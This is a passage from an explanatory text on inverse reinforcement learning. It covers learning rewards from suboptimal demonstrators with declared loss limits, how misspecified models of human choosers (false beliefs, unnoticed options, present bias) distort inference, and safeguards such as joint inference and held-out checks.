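A new demonstrator shrinks the set of feasible rewards exactly when their limit is smaller than the largest loss they could have under those rewards. In the tree, once the observer has seen the first person, someone who accepts job X could be losing at most 0.6, which happens at $x = 0$ and $y = 1$, so any limit below 0.6 rules out some rewards.

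A second condition is easier to check. If the new demonstrator spends a share $\alpha$ of their time on actions that nobody has tried before, and the others have tried $n$ combinations of state and action, a limit below $\alpha/n$ is enough. The proof uses a reward of $1/n$ for each combination already tried and zero for the rest. The earlier demonstrators are all optimal under this reward, so it is feasible, but the new demonstrator falls short of the optimum by $\alpha/n$. With 50 combinations and $\alpha = 0.2$, the limit has to be below 0.004. All the rewards add up to one, so the best policy earns only 0.02 per step here, which makes the limit less strict than it sounds.

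#### When the set is as good as a perfect demonstrator's

The observer wants the truly best policy to be optimal under every remaining reward. Let $L(r, d)$ be the loss of a policy with occupancy $d$ under reward $r$, and let $d^*$ be the occupancy of the truly best policy. Kim and colleagues bound the largest value of $L(r, d^*)$ over the remaining rewards in two ways, assuming the declared limits are true.

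The first bound applies when some demonstrator, or a weighted average of several, behaves almost like the best policy. The largest loss is then at most $\varepsilon$ plus the total difference between the two occupancies. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.02 and a demonstrator spends 5% of their time on the wrong actions, that time is also missing from the right actions, so the difference is 0.1 and the bound is 0.12.

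The second bound doesn't require anyone to behave like the best policy. Take a wrong reward $r$, under which the best policy loses more than $\delta$, and any reward $r'$ under which it is optimal. For each demonstrator,

$$L(r, d_k) = L(r, d^*) + (r - r')\cdot(d^* - d_k) + L(r', d_k)$$

The first term is more than $\delta$. Suppose the second is positive, meaning that moving from $r'$ to $r$ helps the best policy more than it helps the demonstrator, and that the demonstrator's loss under $r'$ is within $\delta$ of their limit. The sum is then more than $\varepsilon_k$, so this demonstrator rules out $r$. If every wrong reward has some $r'$ and some demonstrator that meet both conditions, the largest loss is at most $\delta$. A slightly stronger version of this requirement ensures that finitely many demonstrators are enough.

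This condition is more demanding than having someone demonstrate each skill. Suppose a task calls for one skill half the time and another skill the other half, and each of two specialists gets one skill right and the other wrong. If the right action is worth 0.5 in both cases and the wrong one nothing, each specialist loses exactly 0.25. The observer knows this and uses it as the limit on each specialist's loss. The observer still can't rule out a reward that gives 0.5 to the wrong action and nothing to the right one in the first case, and 0.25 to either action in the second. Under this reward, one specialist loses 0.25 and the other loses nothing, so both are within their limits, but the policy that is best under the true reward also loses 0.25.

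#### Grid worlds and a language model

A constant reward satisfies all the limits, so Kim and colleagues pick the feasible reward that most favours the average demonstrator over a poor baseline policy, such as acting at random. They can also require that actions nobody took be worse by some margin, or add comparisons between demonstrators. For example, if one demonstrator beats another by at least 0.1 and the second beats a third by at least 0.2, the best and worst policies must differ by at least 0.3, which rules out a constant reward.

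They tested the method on their 20-by-20 grid, which has a goal in one corner and 20 portals that jump to other cells. In the first experiment, each demonstrator knew how to use one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was perfect. In the second, each demonstrator knew about only one portal, and no two knew about the same one. Every demonstrator provided 100 runs and had the same limit, 0.1. The table shows the best policy's loss under the selected reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

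| | Declared limits | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Improving demonstrators: 1 | 0.428 | 0.594 |
| Improving demonstrators: 20 | 0.002 | 0.330 |
| Specialists: 1 | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| Specialists: 20 | 0.043 | 0.550 |

The specialists' results are more striking because none of them knew more than one portal. However, the experiment measured the loss under one selected reward, while the theorems are about the worst reward in the set, so the selection rule may partly explain the results.

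The second test used a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and arithmetic problems that take up to five calls to tools for adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and raising to a power. Each of five demonstrators could use one tool correctly and made wrong calls to the others. The researchers trained the model to score responses, then checked how often it scored a perfect response above one with a small error. With the declared limits, it did so 64% of the time after learning from one demonstrator and 75% after learning from all five. Maximum entropy averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing, because it learned to favour the errors that most demonstrators made. The test shows that the model learned to recognise better answers, but the researchers didn't train a model to produce them. This version replaces the exact constraints with penalties for breaking them, so the guarantees no longer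 strictly apply.

### One perfect demonstrator

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* also uses declared limits but requires one demonstrator to be perfect. In the job-and-course tree, if the person who applies and takes job Y makes no mistakes and the person who accepts job X loses at most 0.05, the area falls from 0.225 to 0.025, compared with 0.056 for two imperfect people.

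The paper explains this with the penalties for actions that the perfect demonstrator never takes. The observer learns from that demonstrator only that these actions are no better than the ones it takes. If an imperfect demonstrator takes one of them, the observer also learns that it can't be much worse. In the simplest example, the perfect demonstrator takes one action and the imperfect one takes another, so the difference between the two rewards must lie between 0 and the limit. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the limit is 0.1, the share of reward pairs that remain falls from 50% to 9.5%. An imperfect demonstrator who copies the perfect one adds no information.

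The limit here applies from every starting state, whereas Kim and colleagues limit only the average loss over the demonstrator's possible starting states. Imperfect demonstrators make the set harder to estimate, partly because the observer needs many observations to find out how often they take an action that they take only occasionally.

### Where the limits come from

In both methods, someone has to set the limits, and the observed choices aren't enough to fully verify them. Limits that are too low may exclude the true rewards, while limits that are too high rule out very little. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous limits and lowering them gradually, while checking how well the learned reward performs on separate data and whether the constraints start to fail. They describe this as a heuristic and leave better methods to future work.

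An empty region proves that at least one limit is too low, if the rest of the model is right. In the original example, setting the limit on each choice below 0.05 would leave the region empty. The limits can still be too low when the region isn't empty, because the choices of someone who makes the same mistake every time may fit some wrong utility vector perfectly, and the smallest slack is then zero.

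## What if the observer's model of the chooser is wrong?

If the region is empty, the observer at least knows that something is wrong. Other errors are more dangerous because they leave a region that looks fine but doesn't contain the chooser's real utilities.

Suppose the chooser in the job-and-course tree has $x = 0.7$ and $y = 0.9$, and believes that the chance of getting into the course is 80%, when it is really 60%. They value applying at $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$, slightly more than job X, so they apply, get in and take job Y. The observer uses the real probability, writes $x \le 0.6y$ and $y \ge 0.5$, and keeps the usual trapezium of area 0.225. The true vector is outside it, because $0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.54$, which is less than 0.7. The correct inequality for this chooser is $x \le 0.8y$, which would leave an area of 0.3.

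No later choice can restore the excluded vector, and some choices make the wrong estimate look precise. If the chooser takes job X over a gamble with a 55% chance of the best outcome, only a triangle of area 0.002 remains, with $x$ between 0.55 and 0.6 and $y$ between 0.917 and 1. The observer seems to have measured both utilities quite precisely, but neither range contains the true value.

The error can persist even after the chooser learns the real odds. Suppose that after a few rejections they realize the chance is 60%, and the next year they accept job X. The observer adds $x \ge 0.6y$, concludes that the chooser is exactly indifferent, and is left with a line segment of possible utilities that excludes the true ones. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier attempts to model people's mistakes assume that the way people choose stays fixed.

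Applying leaves this chooser 0.16 worse off, but an adviser who trusted the trapezium would see no risk in recommending the course, since applying is best for every vector in the trapezium.

### Options the chooser never noticed

Now suppose $x = 0.1$ and $y = 0.3$, and the chooser never hears about the start-up. They apply, because $0.6 \times 0.3$ is more than 0.1, and then take job Y because it is the only option they know about. The observer infers $y \ge 0.5$, which again excludes the true value, 0.3.

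Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts after overlooking a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices or fewer peanuts.

An option the chooser didn't notice misleads the observer only if it was better than the one the chooser took. Otherwise the extra inequality is true, even though the chooser never made the comparison, and it gives the observer more information. Freedman and colleagues found this pattern in simulated grid worlds, where a person demonstrates the best route they know of and a robot has its own list of the routes the person could have taken. The table shows how much the robot lost on average, compared with a robot that had the right list.

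| Did the person know the best route? | The robot's list | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out some of the person's routes | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds routes the person didn't have | −0.04 |
| Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds routes the person didn't have | 0.228 |
| No | Does both | 2.059 |

The largest loss in the last row was 24.7. In that row, the person's route can be the worst on the robot's list, so every comparison suggests the opposite of what the person prefers. In one case, the person had only bad routes and picked the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list contained shorter routes with less lava, so the robot concluded that the person wanted long routes and lava.

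Freedman and colleagues suggest making the list of options too long rather than too short, since a list that includes everything the chooser considered usually contains something worse than what they chose. That advice suits their robot, which weighs probabilities and faces randomly generated lists. With exact inequalities at a final decision, a list that is too short is safer. Adding even one option better than the chosen one can rule out the true utilities, while omitting a rejected option only loses information. The observer will notice that the list is too short if the chooser takes something that isn't on it.

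### Present bias

People often don't discount by the same factor at every step. They behave more as if a reward $t$ steps away counted for $1/(1+kt)$ of its value, a pattern called *hyperbolic discounting*. With $k = 1$ per day, someone takes 100 dollars now over 110 tomorrow. They also prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30, but when day 30 comes, they switch to the 100 dollars.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, describe someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of $-1$, exercising at the next step has a reward of $-16$, and the benefits one step later are worth $30$. The person divides a reward $t$ steps away by $1 + kt$. With $k = 1$, the plan to join and exercise is worth $-1 - 8 + 10 = 1$ beforehand. Once the person is at the gym, exercising is worth $-16 + 15 =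 -1$, so they would rather go home.

What they do depends on how they handle the change. A *resolute* chooser sticks to the original plan. A *naive* one doesn't see the change coming, and a *sophisticated* one does. An observer who assumes ordinary discounting with a factor of 0.9 would draw these conclusions:

| Chooser | Behaviour | Observer's main inference | True for this person? |
|---|---|---|---|
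| Resolute | Joins and exercises | $m + 0.9e + 0.81b \ge 0$ | Yes |
| Naive | Joins and goes home | $m \ge 0$ | No |
| Sophisticated | Never joins | $m + 0.9e + 0.81b \le 0$ | No |

The observer concludes from the naive chooser's behaviour that paying for a membership is pleasant in itself, because the backward procedure uses the later choice to value the earlier one, while the naive chooser joined because of a plan they later dropped. An observer who knew about the naivety and the discount curve would instead write $e + b/2 \le 0$ for going home and, given that joining is a cost, $m + e/2 + b/3 \ge 0$ for joining. These inequalities are still linear, and the true rewards satisfy both.

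*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) lets the observer infer the type of chooser from the choices. In the main example, Alice takes the shortest path to a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop on the way and ends up eating there. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The observer assigns probabilities to combinations of utilities, beliefs, discount rate, level of random error and type of chooser, and updates them together. The observer concludes that Alice either chooses very erratically or is naive. If she is naive, she values the café more than the donut shop, but not by enough to resist it. Beth may be avoiding temptation, or she may have been heading for a noodle shop on her route without knowing that it was closed.

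The researchers compared these inferences with people's. In the first experiment, 120 people who knew that the chooser usually went to the café rated temptation as the best explanation for both routes. In the second, 71 people saw one of the routes without that background and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation, and the model also favoured those explanations. In the third, 50 people saw someone eat twice at the donut shop and once at the café, which they reached by Beth's detour. The model gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the café, and 54% of participants agreed.

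That last figure has a margin of error of 7 points, so it is compatible with an even split. It still counts against the simple rule that people prefer whatever they choose most often. But the experiments compare the model with human judgement, not with anyone's known preferences, so they can't show that either is right.

Simulations, in which the true rewards are known, suggest that using the wrong model can matter more than the bias itself. According to *Human irrationality* (2021), when the observer had the right model, the accuracy of the inferences differed between biases, but treating every biased chooser as randomly imperfect reduced accuracy by much more than those differences. In one case, a chooser who could see only four steps ahead went to the only reward within sight. The observer inferred that this reward couldn't be much smaller than another one further away.

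### Can behaviour separate values from mistakes?

In these examples, an observer who knew which mistake the chooser was making could write the right inequalities. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the observer can't learn this from behaviour alone.

They describe a chooser as a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. Even if the observer knows the complete policy $\pi$, all they can require is that

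$$p(R) = \pi$$

For any reward function, some planner satisfies this equation, such as one that produces $\pi$ regardless of the rewards, so the behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function.

The obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the rewards, and find three very simple explanations of any policy:

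1. The chooser wants nothing and follows $\pi$ anyway.
2. The chooser gets a reward of 1 for each action in $\pi$ and 0 for any other, and always takes the largest immediate reward.
3. The chooser gets −1 for each action in $\pi$ and 0 for any other, and always takes the smallest immediate reward.

These explanations are simple because each can be built from the shortest program that describes a fitting pair. Running that pair's planner on its rewards produces $\pi$, and a few more instructions turn $\pi$ into any of the three explanations. The chooser's real values and biases therefore can't have a much shorter description than the three explanations do. The second explanation isn't unusual, since it uses the same rewards as Lazzati and Metelli's centroid in the states the chooser visits.

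The observer can also reverse the real explanation of the choices in a decision tree by replacing every utility $u$ with $1 - u$ and assuming that the chooser minimizes expected utility. This predicts the same choices, in this tree and every other, and the description is longer by little more than two minus signs.

More data doesn't favour the real values over the first explanation. A few utilities can replace a long list of thousands of choices, but the first explanation can use them too. Its program can work out each choice from the real utilities and the real planning rule, even though the explanation describes the chooser as wanting nothing. It therefore stays almost as short however many choices there are.

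Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge two weaker steps in the argument. First, the length of a program depends on the programming language, and in a sufficiently odd language the true explanation could be the shortest by far, so they have to assume a "reasonable" language. Second, they give only informal reasons for thinking that the true explanation is more complex than the three simple ones, namely that human biases are very detailed and that people disagree about what is rational. The argument for the mirror image doesn't depend on this second step.

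*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post on the paper, notes that explanations that make the same predictions are equally useful for prediction, and that no data can change their relative probability. This is a serious problem for an observer who wants to help the chooser, because an observer who accepted the mirror image would try to bring about the worst outcome.

The theorem doesn't rule out inference by an observer who makes some assumptions about values or planning that don't come from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and argue that people must share some, since they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. The linear-constraint method already relies on several. Labelling one outcome as the best and another as the worst excludes the mirror image, and a limit on how much the chooser loses would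 often exclude it too. Inference is harder with weak assumptions. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) report in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, in an earlier attempt, it was difficult to learn people's biases from their behaviour on similar tasks without prior knowledge of the biases.

### How much error can the observer afford?

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) notes that every method that learns rewards from people contains a model of those people. No such model is perfect, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred rewards.

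Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study when an observer with unlimited data is guaranteed to learn a reward with the same optimal policies as the real one. If the observer assumes perfect choices, any departure from that assumption breaks the guarantee. An observer who assumes *Boltzmann rationality*, meaning that worse mistakes are rarer, keeps the guarantee for any chooser who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. Under either assumption, the guarantee fails if the observer has the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities.

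This standard is strict because a reward that is almost right counts as a failure. In a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the error on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two rewards rank all policies identically. They prove that if the observer's discount factor or transition probabilities are wrong by any amount, the error can be at least 0.5, at which point the two rewards have almost nothing in common.

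The example of the person who can live in the city or the country shows how this happens. Suppose a year in the city has a reward of 1, a year in the country 12, moving to the country −90 and moving back 100. If the person's discount factor is 0.89, staying in the city is worth about 9.1 and moving to the country about 7.1, so they stay. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 calculates that, with these rewards, staying would be worth 10 and moving 18. When the person stays, the observer therefore excludes the true rewards. The large negative reward for moving and the higher rewards afterwards nearly cancel, so a small change in the discount factor can reverse the decision. With the rewards in the earlier version of this example, the person would move under either discount factor, so the observer's error would not exclude the true rewards.

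Hong and colleagues are more optimistic. They also construct a worst case, in which a tiny change in the chooser's behaviour leads to a huge error, but the change has to affect precisely the actions that the observer happens to see. They then assume that the probability of each action varies smoothly with the reward weights and has a single peak (more exactly, that it is strongly log-concave). In that case the expected squared error in the weights is at most

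$$\frac{2}{c}\,D$$

where $c$ measures how sharp the peak is and $D$ is the average divergence between the chooser's real behaviour and the observer's model of it. Halving the divergence halves the bound.

They also show that if the observer assumes the wrong discount factor, $D$ is at most proportional to the error. But the constant can be very large. With five actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the limit on $D$ is about 9. The divergence between always taking one action and choosing evenly among all five is only 1.6, so the limit is not very informative here.

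Their experiments are more encouraging than the bound. In three grid worlds and a spacecraft-landing game, they simulated choosers who were short-sighted, misjudged the environment or were still learning. They also built a model of human play from ten people's attempts at the landing game. In each case, the inferred reward became more accurate as the observer's model improved. But the observer had to infer only one number, such as the reward at the goal or the position of the landing pad, and the analysis assumes that the data determine it uniquely.

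This probably explains most of the disagreement. Skalse and Abate's examples only work if every transition can have its own reward, and they say that restricting the possible rewards may remove some of the bad cases. Small errors are therefore less of a problem for an observer who uses a few well-chosen features, provided that the chooser cares about those features and nothing else.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) covers another favourable case, in which the chooser behaves in every environment exactly as someone with slightly different rewards would. The inferred reward then transfers about as well as the chooser's own behaviour. This case includes a chooser who is slightly mistaken about the goal or more erratic than the observer assumes. It doesn't include the false belief about the course, because that belief makes job Y look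 as if it were worth 1.2 when the chooser has to apply for it, but not when someone offers it directly.

### Safeguards and their costs

The simplest safeguard is to allow more slack. In the first example, the observer has to relax $x \le 0.6y$ to $x \le 0.6y + 0.16$ before the region contains the true vector, which increases the region's area from 0.225 to 0.305. But the choices already fit without any slack, so the observer can't infer the 0.16 from them and has to know how badly people misjudge their chances.

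Another safeguard is to infer beliefs and utilities together. If $p$ is the chance of admission that the chooser has in mind, applying implies

$$x \le p\,y$$

With $p$ unknown, this multiplies two unknowns and is no longer linear. The observer can still solve the linear problem for each plausible value of $p$ and combine the regions, which gives these areas:

| Believed chance of admission | Applies and takes job Y | Accepts job X |
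|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.225 | 0.625 |
| Between 40% and 80% | 0.300 | 0.750 |
| Anything from 0 to 100% | 0.375 | 1 |

The observer learns nothing in the bottom right cell, because someone who thinks they have no chance of admission will accept job X no matter how little they like it. Joint inference is therefore useful only if the observer can limit what the chooser might believe, for example by asking them what they think their chances are.

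*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) extends the idea to other aspects of decision-making. It separates how a chooser turns observations into beliefs from how the chooser turns beliefs into actions, and either part can be biased. The observer decides which aspects to fix in advance and infers the rest, which can include optimism or how flexibly the chooser decides. Each extra unknown gives the observer another way to explain the same choices.

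Even an observer who knows the chooser's bias exactly may not be able to work out the right plan for them. Suppose an adviser wants to find the plan that someone with hyperbolic discounting would choose without it. In their work on discounting, Skalse and Abate prove that, in almost any environment where every run ends, other rewards fit the person's behaviour equally well but lead to a different plan. This holds even if the adviser knows the discount curve and has unlimited data, unless the person's discounting and the discounting used for the plan treat the first step of delay identically.

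The observer can also hold out some choices and check whether the region predicts them. These choices must come from situations other than the original tree, since repeats of that tree will always pass. In the first example, the region implies that the chooser would turn down job X for any gamble with more than a 60% chance of the best outcome, but the real threshold is 70%. If the odds of each test gamble are picked at random, one choice in ten reveals the error on average, and the observer needs 29 choices for a 95% chance of catching it.

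With exact inequalities, adding those choices to the region would reveal the same error by making the region empty. Holding them back is more useful when the model allows slack or random mistakes, because either can account for a wrong prediction and hide the error. But the observer can't use the held-back choices to narrow the region. The check also can't detect the mirror image, which would predict them all correctly.
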